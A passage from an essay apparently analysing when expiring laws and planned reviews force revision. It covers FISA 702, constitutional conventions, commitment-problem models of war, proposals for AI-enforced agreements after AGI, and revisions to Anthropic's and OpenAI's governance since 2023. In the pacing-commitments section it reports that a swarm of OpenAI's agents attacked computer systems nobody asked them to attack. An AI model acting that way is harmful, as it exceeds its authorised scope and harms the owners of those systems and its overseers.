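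In the spring of 2026 the House passed a three-year extension of FISA Section 702, but the Senate declined to take it up (The Washington Times, 2026). The two sides still seemed to be moving towards a compromise without a warrant requirement. Then President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing official known for attacking Trump's opponents, as acting head of the intelligence agencies. Even Democrats close to the agencies then refused to renew the law (Michigan Public, *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed*, 2026). Trump also tied an extension to an election bill (ASA, *FISA Section 702 Lapses as Congress and White House Clash Over Extension*, 2026). The law lapsed on 12 June over disputes that had little to do with how it had worked.

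Surveillance continued after the lapse because existing orders remain valid until they expire, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains. In March, a court had reportedly approved another year of collection, which can therefore continue until 17 March 2027. After that, the government would generally have to show a court probable cause for each target. It had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025.

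The midterm elections in November then made timing matter to both sides. Supporters of the law want to add an extension to the annual defence bill before the new Democratic majority takes office, according to Baratta's *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (2026). Opponents want to wait, and Demand Progress' *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (2026) argues that reformers will have more leverage in the next Congress. The question was still open on 20 November, when Sledge's *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (2026) quoted Senator Ron Wyden, a leading critic of the law, as saying he had never felt so close to real reform.

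### How often expiring laws lapse

Some laws with expiry dates lapse, while others are renewed or made permanent. The Patriot Act of 2001 gave the American government new investigative powers, and 16 of its provisions were due to expire at the end of 2005. Congress made 14 of them permanent in 2006. It renewed the other two several times, and they lapsed in 2020. The 1994 ban on certain assault weapons lapsed on schedule in 2004. Congress passed a temporary tax credit for research in 1981 and extended it more than a dozen times, with one gap of a year, before making it permanent in 2015.

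The American states tried sunset clauses on a larger scale. Between 1976 and the early 1980s, about three dozen passed laws that would close some agencies unless the legislature renewed them. The campaign group Common Cause counted roughly 1,500 reviews by 1982. About one agency in five closed, almost a third continued with changes, and fewer than half continued much as before. The reviews were therefore more than a formality, but many of the agencies were small licensing boards with few defenders. About a dozen states later repealed or suspended their sunset laws, partly because the reviews took so much time.

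Expiry may also have no practical effect. Many American spending programmes need one law to authorise them and another to fund them. For 2024, Congress provided $516 billion to programmes whose authorisations had expired, according to the Congressional Budget Office. A count of lapsed laws would include these authorisations, even though the programmes continued.

Britain came closest to trying Jefferson's plan. In 2022 its government proposed that most laws inherited from the European Union should lapse at the end of 2023 unless ministers chose to keep them. Officials kept finding more of these laws, and the total reached about 4,800. In May 2023 the government reversed the default, so that only about 600 listed laws would lapse. Reviewing thousands of laws by one date was too much work, and an important law could have lapsed because nobody remembered to save it.

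### Asking voters about a new constitution

Fourteen American states have provisions for asking voters every ten, sixteen or twenty years whether to hold a constitutional convention. The existing constitution stays in force unless they vote yes, whereas Jefferson wanted constitutions to expire unless they were renewed.

In November 2026, Michigan voters rejected a constitutional convention, an idea they had repeatedly turned down before (House, 2026, *Michigan elections*). Their constitution is now 63 years old, and the question will return in sixteen years. On the day they rejected the convention, they approved limits on political contributions from utilities and government contractors (Arney, 2026, *Constitutional convention fails, Money Out of Politics approved*). Voters therefore seem willing to accept a change when they can see exactly what it is.

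A constitutional convention can propose changes to any part of the constitution. Before New York voted in 2017 on whether to hold one, trade unions warned that it might remove the constitution's protection of public pensions, and 83% of voters said no. People with very different fears can all vote against a convention, while its supporters have to hope that it will produce the particular changes they want.

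Automatic ballot questions on whether to hold a constitutional convention have sometimes led to change. Hawaii's voters approved a convention in 1976, and two years later they accepted all 34 of the amendments it proposed. But no automatic question has led to a convention since Rhode Island's voters said yes in 1984. In Maryland in 2010, 54% of those who answered the question wanted a convention, but the rules required a majority of everyone who voted in the election. A duty to review is also of little use if the people who must start the review can ignore it, as in Oklahoma, where the constitution requires a vote at least every twenty years but the legislature has not held one since 1970.

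### When a planned review changes anything

A deadline is most likely to produce revision when both sides would lose from a lapse and the critics have enough votes to block renewal. The critics can then trade their votes for specific changes, as they did over section 702 in 2024. Revision is also more likely if they have learned something since the last decision and can change one part of the law without reopening the rest.

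Renewal tends to become routine when a law has organised supporters and its critics are few or have little to gain from a lapse. Congress renewed Section 702 unchanged in 2012, the year before Edward Snowden's disclosures made the programme widely known. If a rule continues by default, as in Michigan and Antarctica, a review may not begin, because people who dislike the rule may fear an open-ended review more.

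A struggle for position is likely when one side expects to be stronger soon after the deadline. Suppose a warrant requirement is worth 10 to reformers and the moderate changes on offer today are worth 2. If they wait, they get the warrant requirement with probability q and otherwise nothing, and they bear a cost c from the lapse in the meantime. They do better to wait if

**10q − c > 2.**

They need a better than 60% chance of winning later if they would lose 4 from a lapse, but only a better than 20% chance if they would lose nothing. The rule that lets surveillance continue after section 702 expires was meant to prevent a dangerous gap, but it also reduces the loss from a lapse (c), which makes waiting more attractive. Drafters who want a deadline to force a decision have to ensure that both sides would lose from a lapse, and they should avoid setting the deadline just before an election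 that may change who decides.

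## Whether agreements made during an AI transition would last

A deadline forces revision only if both sides would still lose from letting the agreement lapse when the date arrives. This condition may not hold for governments that sign an agreement shortly before artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. Some researchers expect AGI to bring about an "intelligence explosion", in which decades of technological change take only a few years. Two countries that were equally strong when they signed might be very unequal by the renewal date.

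Some writers think AI could enforce an agreement for millions of years, but theories of war suggest that the agreement might collapse as soon as one side pulled ahead. The outcome depends in large part on whether the means of enforcement would be ready before the balance of power shifted.

### The case for permanence

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman made the fullest case for permanence in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. They define lock-in as an event after which far fewer long-run outcomes remain likely than before. They argue that AGI would make it possible to preserve detailed values without loss and build institutions that competently pursue them. If most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and let it defend itself, they argue, it could last for millions of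 years. They claim only that this is feasible, and say little about how likely it is.

The philosopher William MacAskill condensed the argument into four steps in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). Suppose that one country or alliance dominates the world and wants to preserve a constitution. It could:

1. train an AGI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as its goal;
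2. give the AGI the power to do so, for instance by making every military and police robot obey the constitution and refer disputes to the AGI;
3. store copies of the AGI in many places, so that no accident could destroy them all;
4. reload the original from time to time, to check that the working versions still have the same goal after years of learning.

MacAskill compares the last step to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the American constitution. Two countries could protect a treaty in the same way if each could verify that all of the other's military and police AIs would obey it.

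The usual causes of political change might then disappear. The table combines examples from both works.

| Cause of change | Past example | What might remove it |
|---|---|---|
| **Death of leaders** | Successions in the Soviet Union and China | Much longer lives, or AI rulers that do not age |
| **New generations** | Young scientists accepting ideas their elders rejected | Choosing the values of AI successors |
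| **Rebellion** | Coups that soldiers join or allow | Armies and police made up of loyal machines |
| **Rivals** | The defeat of Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years | One dominant power, or defences too strong to attack |
| **New technology** | The printing press and the spread of Protestantism | Reaching a point where little remains to invent |

Ageing may matter less than some of the other causes. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis in which Anders Sandberg found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing.

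The AI systems might also change their goals as they learn. An institution could guard against this by resetting them often, having less experienced copies supervise more experienced ones, and letting several copies vote. If each of three copies has an independent 1% chance of a wrong decision, a majority will be wrong only about three times in 10,000. Voting doesn't help if every copy makes the same mistake. A very cautious institution could avoid the arguments that cause problems, or even halt philosophical and technological progress. Finnveden and colleagues are less sure about controlling AI goals than about storing information or defending a dominant institution. They are most confident about stability on Earth for millions of years, because a society willing to stagnate could probably achieve it.

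The institution would not need all these protections at the start. MacAskill imagines leaders who can expect to hold power for ten years, use that time to secure another twenty, and then use the twenty to secure forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". It works only if the risk of losing power keeps shrinking, so in Greif and Laitin's terms the regime would have to be strongly self-reinforcing. If the risk stayed at 10% at every stage, the leaders would have a 35% chance of surviving ten stages and would eventually fall. If it started at 10% and halved at each stage, they would have about an 81% chance of never falling.

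A permanent institution could still change. The values that persist may, in MacAskill's words, include "a recipe for how they might reflect and change over time". Finnveden and colleagues think it might be good for an institution to resist every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as voting. An AI could enforce Jefferson's nineteen-year limit on laws as faithfully as a ban on amendments, and it could make Oklahoma's legislature hold the vote that the state's constitution requires. However, the people who wrote the rules for change would have decided who may revise what, and later generations might find those rules very hard to alter.

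Finnveden and colleagues suggest that groups with different values could build AI systems around a compromise and give those systems the power to uphold it. Such enforcement might also have helped the elite that refused a constitutional monarchy because nobody could hold the middle class to its promise.

### Hanson's objections

The economist Robin Hanson criticised an earlier version of MacAskill's argument in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022). He pointed out that the values of firms, cities and nations can change a great deal even though these institutions can last indefinitely, and that software, which can also last indefinitely, changes too and "consistently rots". He thought that lasting control of the world would require a single AI to get far ahead of everyone else, which he considered unlikely. He also warned that a central power strong enough to hold back competition while humanity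 reflects on its values could itself cause the lock-in that MacAskill fears.

The comparison with firms is weaker than it looks, because a firm cannot restore its founders from a backup to inspect its current management. The point about software is better, but old programs fail largely because the machines and programs around them change, and an institution that controlled the whole world could slow or stop those changes. Two rivals with a treaty could not safely do this, because each would worry that the other was still advancing in secret. The case for permanence is therefore much stronger for a world government than for a treaty between independent powers.

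MacAskill's treaty would also be hard to verify, because each side would have to understand the other's AI well enough to know what it will do. He relies on future research to make that possible. Hanson's warning about central power applies too, because an enforcer that could hold the United States and China to good terms could also enforce bad ones.

### Promises that a stronger state will not keep

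War is destructive, so there should nearly always be some peaceful settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) explains how states can fail to reach one even if they know each other's strength and aims perfectly. They may face a commitment problem, in which one side will have reason to break the settlement later and nobody can stop it.

Fearon illustrates this with two gunslingers. Each would rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. The threat of retaliation keeps Greif and Laitin's merchants honest, but a dead gunslinger can't retaliate, so it makes no difference how patient they both are. A country that expects its rival to gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to take control of everything, is in a similar position.

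Fearon thinks that fear of decline has caused more wars than the advantage of striking first. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) traced both causes to large, rapid shifts in power. The following example illustrates his reasoning with invented numbers. Suppose two states share territory that yields 1 a year. A war would permanently destroy a tenth of this income and give the rest to the winner. Each state has an even chance of winning today, but from next year one of them will have an 80% chance. Both states have a discount factor of 0.9.

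For the declining state, fighting today is worth 0.5 × 0.9/(1 − 0.9), or 4.5. If it keeps the peace, the rising state can offer it at most the whole of this year's income. From next year, the rising state could expect 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 a year from war and will accept no less, which leaves 0.28 for the declining state. Peace is therefore worth at most

1 + 0.9 × 0.28/(1 − 0.9) = 3.52,

and the declining state attacks. An equal split for ever would be worth 5 to each state, and war is worth only 4.5 to each, but the rising state cannot credibly promise to accept half once it can get 0.72. The declining state need not expect an attack in future. As Fearon puts it, it fears the peace it would have to accept.

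The speed of the shift matters as much as its size. In this example, the declining state attacks if its rival's chance of winning jumps from 50% to more than about 68% in a single year. If the chance instead rises by three points a year until it reaches 80%, the states can keep adjusting their shares and avoid war. An intelligence explosion would probably be more like the sudden jump.

Fearon's example is Germany in 1914, whose leaders took risks partly because they feared Russia's growing military power. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, but Fearon thinks such a promise would have been too obviously unenforceable to be worth proposing. The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies his argument to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, and concludes that commitment problems create a significant risk of war before anyone builds it.

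### What two equal powers could gain from a deal

Two powers with equal chances of dominating the world would have a lot to gain from sharing it. Fin Moorhouse gives an example in Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), in which the United States and China are equally likely to gain a decisive strategic advantage. The winner will control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. Both countries value resources logarithmically, so going from 10 units to 100 is as good as going from 1,000 to 10,000.

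On a base-10 logarithmic scale, 10,000 units are worth 4 and 1 unit is worth 0. An even gamble between them is worth 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 0 = 2, the same as having 100 units for certain. Under a deal to share equally, each country would get 5,000 units, which is fifty times those 100 units.

More generally, a country with probability p of winning values the gamble at 10⁴ᵖ units and will not accept less in a deal. As it becomes clearer which country would win, the country that is ahead demands more, and the two have less to gain from a deal.

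| Leader's chance of winning | Leader's minimum | Other side's minimum | Left to share |
|---|---|---|---|
| **50%** | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| **80%** | 1,585 | 6 | 8,409 |
| **90%** | 3,981 | 3 | 6,016 |
| **95%** | 6,310 | 2 | 3,688 |
| **99%** | 9,120 | 1 | 879 |

Moorhouse concludes that both countries should prefer an early deal, even if one is already ahead. Suppose the leader's chance is 80%, and next year's news will move it to 65% or 95% with equal probability. The amount left to share would then be 9,577 or 3,688, averaging about 6,630, compared with 8,409 today. The other side can offer the leader enough to make signing now worthwhile, even if the leader hopes for better terms later.

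These gains depend heavily on how much the two governments dislike risk. A government that valued every unit equally would value the gamble at 5,000.5 units and have no reason to accept half. Leaders who care about national supremacy for its own sake may be closer to this position than to Moorhouse's assumption. His calculation also leaves out anything the parties might learn by waiting, though elsewhere he treats the risk of rash decisions as the main argument against early deals.

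In the same example, the deal might not last. Both countries prefer an equal split to the gamble only while each has roughly an 8% to 92% chance of winning, and the odds can still change after they sign. If both continue to develop AI and one reaches a 95% chance of winning, that country values the gamble at 6,310 units and the deal at 5,000.

### Making the deal hold

One remedy Moorhouse considers is an agreement to grow in step, so that each country could punish small violations before they added up to a decisive lead. This would turn the deal into a repeated game like the merchants', but only if each side could observe the other's strength and no single violation could be decisive. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences against nuclear weapons for a similar reason, to keep both superpowers vulnerable to retaliation.

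Each country could also authorize AI systems to retaliate automatically, or even to harm their own side if it cheated. The two could instead jointly build an AI-controlled force to uphold the treaty, or merge some of their functions, as European countries did with trade policy, until breaking away became too damaging. Moorhouse is "more hopeful than not" that some combination would work, but he acknowledges that an early deal would have to rely on largely untested methods. This is a problem because a deal would bring the greatest gains before the means of enforcing it are ready.

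An unreliable deal may still be worth making. If failure merely returned both countries to even odds of winning, a deal with a 10% chance of holding would be better than no deal. But suppose a country expects that the deal would fail because its rival cheated, and that this would cut the country's chance of winning from 50% to 10%. It should then sign only if the deal has nearly an even chance of holding.

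Another approach is to keep the odds from changing. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead other countries in limiting the size of AI training runs and restricting dangerous research until it is safe to go further. Restricting research helps keep the limit on training runs effective, because better methods can produce a more dangerous system with the same amount of computing power. Even modest limits are controversial, though. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026) argues against treating talks between the two governments as an arms control negotiation over mutual limits.

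### Revising the deal in stages

Moorhouse suggests that a first agreement might divide only the resources likely to be useful within about twenty years, and commit the parties to negotiating over the rest near the end of that time. He compares this to the review provision in the Antarctic Treaty. A limited term reduces the harm if leaders misjudge their interests or rely on AI advice they do not fully understand.

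However, the stronger side would get better terms at the renegotiation, though a temporary deal would still keep most of its value unless power became very unequal. Suppose the countries start with equal chances of winning, one later reaches a 90% chance, and each then gets half of the amount left to share. The leader gets 6,989 units in total and the other gets 3,011. Before either knows which will lead, this prospect is worth about 4,590 units to each, compared with 5,000 from a permanent equal split. If the leader's chance reaches 99% instead, the prospect is worth only about 2,050.

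The greater danger is that the parties will race for a strong position before the deal expires. A country that raised its chance from 50% to 90% would gain nearly 2,000 units, so it would have reason to spend much of that gain on getting ahead. If both countries did this, the odds might stay even and the spending would be wasted. Moorhouse thinks this pressure could cause the original deal to break down.

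Lawyers have long dealt with contracts that outlast the conditions they were signed under. O'Keefe's *Stable Agreements in Turbulent Times* collects legal tools that might preserve an agreement's intent through the arrival of advanced AI. Drafters may not know which future will occur, and may not even be able to list the possibilities or picture life in one of them. O'Keefe therefore recommends postponing some binding decisions, within limits the parties set in advance.

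| Tool | How it works | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| **Option** | One party can accept a fixed offer later | The parties must specify the offer now |
| **Impossibility** | A court releases a party after an event that upsets a basic assumption of the contract | Courts apply it only in extreme cases |
| **Standard** | A broad duty, such as "best efforts", gets its exact meaning from later circumstances | Courts may find it too vague to enforce |
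| **Renegotiation** | Certain events oblige the parties to seek new terms | They may fail to agree |
| **Third-party decision** | An expert, board or arbitrator settles disputes | Somebody may still have to enforce the decision |

Courts are strict about what counts as impossible. In one of O'Keefe's examples, a builder who has agreed to repair a grain elevator no longer has to do so if the elevator burns down. But a shipowner who has agreed to carry wheat from Texas to Iran must go round Africa at no extra charge if war closes the Suez Canal. Treaty law has a similar doctrine, *rebus sic stantibus* ("things thus standing"), which in principle allows a state to leave a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances, though no state has ever invoked it successfully in court.

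These tools suit companies better than great powers. If an AI company promised to share its profits and then outgrew all its competitors, a court could still seize its assets, at least while the state remained stronger than the company. O'Keefe notes that a radical shift in bargaining power can spoil a renegotiation, and suggests making the stronger party pay heavily if talks fail. Between states, that penalty would be hard to collect from a country that had just become the most powerful in the world.

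Moorhouse also proposes voiding rules, mainly for deals between individuals. An AI model the parties had agreed on could cancel a deal if one of them had made a serious mistake, judged by what was knowable at the time. Losing a bet would not in itself count as a mistake. He is thinking of cases such as Russia in the 1990s, when most people sold their vouchers for shares of the national wealth almost immediately for trivial sums.

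A rule that voids an agreement if an AI model judges it a mistake would be dangerous in a power-sharing treaty. Whichever country pulled ahead would have a strong incentive to argue that the treaty had been a mistake, and the other country could lose nearly everything if the treaty were voided.

Moorhouse's other safeguard, a cap on how much anyone can sign away, looks more promising for states. Suppose the two countries agree only that the winner will give a tenth of its 10,000 units to the loser. With even odds, this deal is worth about 3,000 units to each, compared with 100 for no deal and 5,000 for an equal split. The country in the lead would prefer it to no deal with up to about a 98% chance of winning, but would prefer an equal split to no deal only up to 92%. The winner would still be tempted not to pay once the contest was over, but cheating would save it 1,000 units, rather than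 the 5,000 it would save under an equal split. A modest deal can therefore keep more than half the value of an ambitious one and be much easier to sustain.

MacAskill has proposed leaving most of the terms of such agreements to be negotiated when an intelligence explosion begins. A panel of experts, guided by technical benchmarks, would declare when that was happening. The United States would promise in advance to pause its most advanced AI development for a month at that point and hold a convention. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too. The delegates would draft treaties on matters such as new weapons, resources in space and the rights of digital minds. They would know far more than negotiators do now and have better advice from AI.

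In Moorhouse's table, the drawback of waiting is that one country might already be well ahead by then. MacAskill wants the panel to act early enough to avoid this, while conventional threats are still effective. But he also expects the United States to have more than a month's lead and to make the final decisions in practice. It might soon be able to ignore whatever the convention had agreed. MacAskill replies that it may keep its word anyway, and that the treaties could include ways to enforce them, such as developing AI jointly from then on.

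### How a power-sharing deal might undermine itself

Greif and Laitin did not write about AI, and the proposals above do not use their theory, so applying the theory to these proposals is an inference. Using it means looking at what a deal would gradually change while both sides were still keeping it. Each of these quasi-parameters could move in either direction.

| Quasi-parameter | How a deal could strengthen itself | How it could weaken itself |
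|---|---|---|
| **Balance of power** | Both sides grow in step | One side makes better use of the peace and pulls ahead |
| **Ability to detect cheating** | Inspectors gain experience and access | Permitted research makes small, hidden projects more dangerous |
| **Cost of leaving** | The two economies come to depend on each other | Greater wealth makes a break easier to afford |
| **Ability to renegotiate** | Regular reviews build working relationships | Officials lose their skills as AI takes over enforcement |

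The balance of power probably matters most. An equal split is self-enforcing over a certain range of odds, just as honest trade is over a range of discount factors. A deal that lets its parties grow at different rates can push the odds out of that range and so collapse. The collapse would be endogenous only if the deal itself had caused much of the shift, for example by giving both sides access to chips that one of them used more effectively. It would be exogenous if an unexpected discovery would have put one country ahead even without the deal.

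The loss of skills is easier to overlook. When the French state turned to local business associations, which it had helped to undermine, it found no organised partners. Similarly, governments that left verification and diplomacy to AI for twenty years might find that nobody knew how to negotiate a replacement agreement.

Better forecasting could either save such a deal or end it early. In the example of the two states, the declining state has no reason to attack this year unless it knows that its rival's chance of winning is about to jump to 80%. An accurate forecast therefore starts the war, but it also gives the rising state a reason to limit its own strength. If that state could credibly limit its chance to 67%, peace would be worth about 5.4 to it and 4.6 to its rival, while war would be worth 4.5 to each. Fearon notes that rising states sometimes have an incentive to give up part of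 their new strength for this reason. Forecasting is likely to lead the two sides to repair the deal if the rising side can limit itself in a way the other can check, and to end the deal early if it can't.

Whether an agreement lasts also depends on where the parties expect the change to level off. Merchants who foresee a decline can keep trading if their returns settle high enough. If both countries expected the leader's chance to settle at 85%, an equal split would still suit them. If they expected it to reach 99%, the weaker side would have to consider acting first. Students in experiments often cooperate for many rounds even when they know when the game will end, but governments with AI advisers may reason further ahead.

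One side may also forecast better than the other. The country with the better AI will probably see the shift first. Like the merchant who alone knows that returns are falling, it may do best to say nothing and keep to the deal until it is ready to break it. A shared forecasting system could reduce this risk if both sides trusted it.

An AI enforcer would remove much of the problem once it was stronger than either country, but the period just before that could be the most dangerous. Each side would know that it had one last chance to seize everything, and that the other side knew this too. The countries could transfer military power to the enforcer in many small steps, each too small to decide the outcome, but both sides would have to verify each step before taking the next.

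## How AI governance arrangements have changed since 2023

Nobody has yet tried a power-sharing treaty or an AI enforcer, but since 2023 companies and governments have made smaller arrangements to govern AI and have already revised most of them. The useful questions about each arrangement are what keeps the parties complying, whether the arrangement itself has changed their reasons for complying, whether it has a written rule for revision, and whether the pressure for change came from outside. After three years, we can often see what changed, but it is too early to tell which cause mattered most.

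### Anthropic's promise to hold back

In September 2023 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, published a Responsible Scaling Policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable. For instance, if a model could help people make biological weapons, Anthropic would have to add stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. The essay *responsible scaling policy v3*, by someone who helped devise such policies in 2023, explains that one aim was to make developers work urgently on safeguards, because they could not go ahead without them.

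No court could enforce this promise when Anthropic made it. The company's main reason to keep it was that staff, recruits and customers might object if it didn't. Anthropic could also rewrite the promise at any time.

| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| **1.0** | September 2023 | Set safeguards for each level of capability |
| **2.0** | October 2024 | Allowed six months between full evaluations instead of three, and made the required tests less specific |
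| **2.1** | March 2025 | Dropped a promise to define tests for the next level before reaching the present one |
| **2.2** | May 2025 | Stopped requiring protection against sophisticated insiders at the third level |
| **3.0** | February 2026 | Separated the company's own plans from what it thinks the whole industry should do |
| **3.1–3.3** | April–May 2026 | Clarified thresholds and gave an oversight body more say in outside reviews |
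| **3.4** | July 2026 | Narrowed the definition of dramatically faster AI progress, and let the company show full risk reports to fewer employees |

Anthropic gave reasons for the early changes. In October 2024 it admitted several lapses, including finishing a set of evaluations three days late, and argued that the short interval had led to rushed work. In May 2025 it relaxed the rule on insiders eight days before it first applied the third level of safeguards to a model. It reasoned that the danger at that level came from large numbers of people misusing a model, not from a few employees stealing one. That may well be right, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is correcting a badly drafted rule or dropping an inconvenient one, especially when the change comes just before the rule would apply.

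The rewrite of February 2026 went much further. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for it. The company had found it hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. As an example of the last, it cited a report in which the research organisation RAND judged that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

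Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) presents the underlying argument as a collective action problem. If one developer paused and the others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the paused developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore recommends strict standards for the industry but adds that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It also wrote that this situation had "not yet arisen", so it changed the rule because of what it expected its rivals to do. In this respect it resembles the elite that rejects a constitutional monarchy because of what would come next.

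The change was less abrupt than Anthropic's account suggests. The first version already allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI recklessly. The 2024 version allowed it to lower its own safeguards if any rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards. By 2026 the exception had become the general rule. In April 2025, OpenAI had similarly reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

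### Did the policy undermine itself?

In some ways Anthropic's policy strengthened itself. The company reports that it developed better filters for dangerous biological requests to meet its own standard, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. California, New York and the European Union then began requiring large developers to publish such frameworks. By 2026 these developers could no longer legally abandon the practice, which they could have done in 2023.

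However, the thresholds became less useful as the models improved. Once Claude could pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, Anthropic could no longer use them to argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial to help settle the question, but more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. A similar problem arose with AI research. In February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic decided that its newest model had not crossed the relevant threshold, but wrote that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult".

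People noticed this erosion, but whether it was endogenous is harder to settle. Anthropic's progress made its tests obsolete, but the policy did not cause that progress, and any other developer's progress would have made them obsolete too. The policy would have been self-undermining only if it helped Anthropic advance faster, for example by attracting researchers who cared about safety. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, claims that many recruits joined because of its responsible practices, so the idea isn't far-fetched, but nobody has measured the effect.

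Growth might also have weakened the promise by making a pause more expensive. A company with $10 billion in yearly sales gives up $250 million if it holds back a product worth a tenth of those sales for three months. With $100 billion in sales, the same restraint costs $2.5 billion, and more employees and investors have a reason to object. Anthropic has grown enormously since 2023, and this is the kind of slow change that Greif and Laitin describe. Anthropic did not include it among the reasons it gave, but a company would be unlikely to publicize such a reason, so the omission is weak evidence either way.

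One of the replacement commitments undermines itself by design. If Anthropic has a model that could automate AI research, or dramatically speed it up, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it promises to delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once the company no longer believes it has a significant lead. Suppose it is four months ahead and counts any lead above two months as significant. If its rivals keep working while it waits, each week of delay shortens the lead by a week, so the promise lapses after about two months. The delay would last longer only if the rivals slowed down too.

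Another commitment covers that case. If all the competitors with such models can make strong arguments for safety, Anthropic promises to match or exceed their precautions, and to delay until it can. This works more like honest trade between the two merchants, since each company's restraint gives the others a reason for theirs. But the commitment applies only if there is "strong evidence" about what happens inside rival companies.

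Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes to it, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body whose members have no financial stake in the company. The company must publish the new text by the day it takes effect and record the differences. Because nobody outside has to agree, this rule makes each weakening of the policy visible but cannot prevent it, and its effect depends on whether outsiders react. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the independent research organisation GovAI, concludes that being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments the company would not follow in practice, but raises the concern that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

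### The pacing commitments of November 2026

Anthropic held back nine months after it stopped promising to do so regardless of what its rivals did. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons in September for slowing down. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors (recursive self-improvement), and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have.

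At the end of November the company went further. It had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. It also paused the general release of new frontier models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve later ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls these measures first steps that the company hopes "to formalize over time". Anthropic has not yet written them into its scaling policy, and on 2 December it still listed the July version as current.

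The measures differ a good deal in how much they would slow AI development. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives estimates by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants a much longer pause.

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| **Six-week delay to one training run** | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2–3 days later |
| **14-day wait, if kept up throughout** | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 weeks later, and of nearly all office work about 4 weeks later |
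| **60–90 day wait, which Amodei wants in law** | About 2 months later, and about 3.5–5 months later |

These are medians with wide uncertainty. The six-week delay has such a small effect in the model because research continues during it, so the eventual training run can use better methods. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial", and commercially it may be, since leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, even if the delay gives the rest of the world little extra time.

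The episode counts against the simplest version of the growth hypothesis, in which higher revenue steadily weakens a company's restraint. On that view, Anthropic should have been least willing to pause when it was largest, but it announced the delay less than two weeks after its shares began trading (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Its competitive position may explain the delay better. In September, Karpf (2026) observed in a sceptical commentary, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, that Anthropic was winning the race. A leading company can give up six weeks more easily than one in third place, and it gains the most if everyone else agrees to slow down. Amodei's stated reasons may still be the real ones, since he could be worried even though his company was ahead.

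Amodei also describes a "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then become more interested in the practice. This would make good conduct self-reinforcing, but he concedes that it works best for the leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that the strategy therefore pulls other companies into a race towards superintelligence as well as one towards safer practices. If the pull towards superintelligence is stronger, the company's lead shortens the time its good practices have to spread.

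Public shareholders are a new influence, and after only a few weeks it is too soon to tell what they will do. Some bought their shares before they knew about the delay. Shareholders' reaction to a second or longer delay would be more informative.

### OpenAI's nonprofit board

OpenAI's governance is the clearest case of an arrangement weakened by its own success. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. It needed far more money than donors would give, so in 2019 it set up a company that could take investment. OpenAI capped the first investors' returns at a hundred times their stake and left the nonprofit's board in control.

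In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, the largest investor, offered to hire them. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

OpenAI's board had the legal power to fire Sam Altman in November 2023, but the company's 2019 structure had created groups that could make that power useless. Employees were about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, and Microsoft could afford to hire the whole staff. In 2019 the employees had no such sum at stake. Many employees also trusted Altman, and the board explained its decision badly. Still, the board would have had a much better chance of prevailing if OpenAI had been a small laboratory with worthless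 shares.

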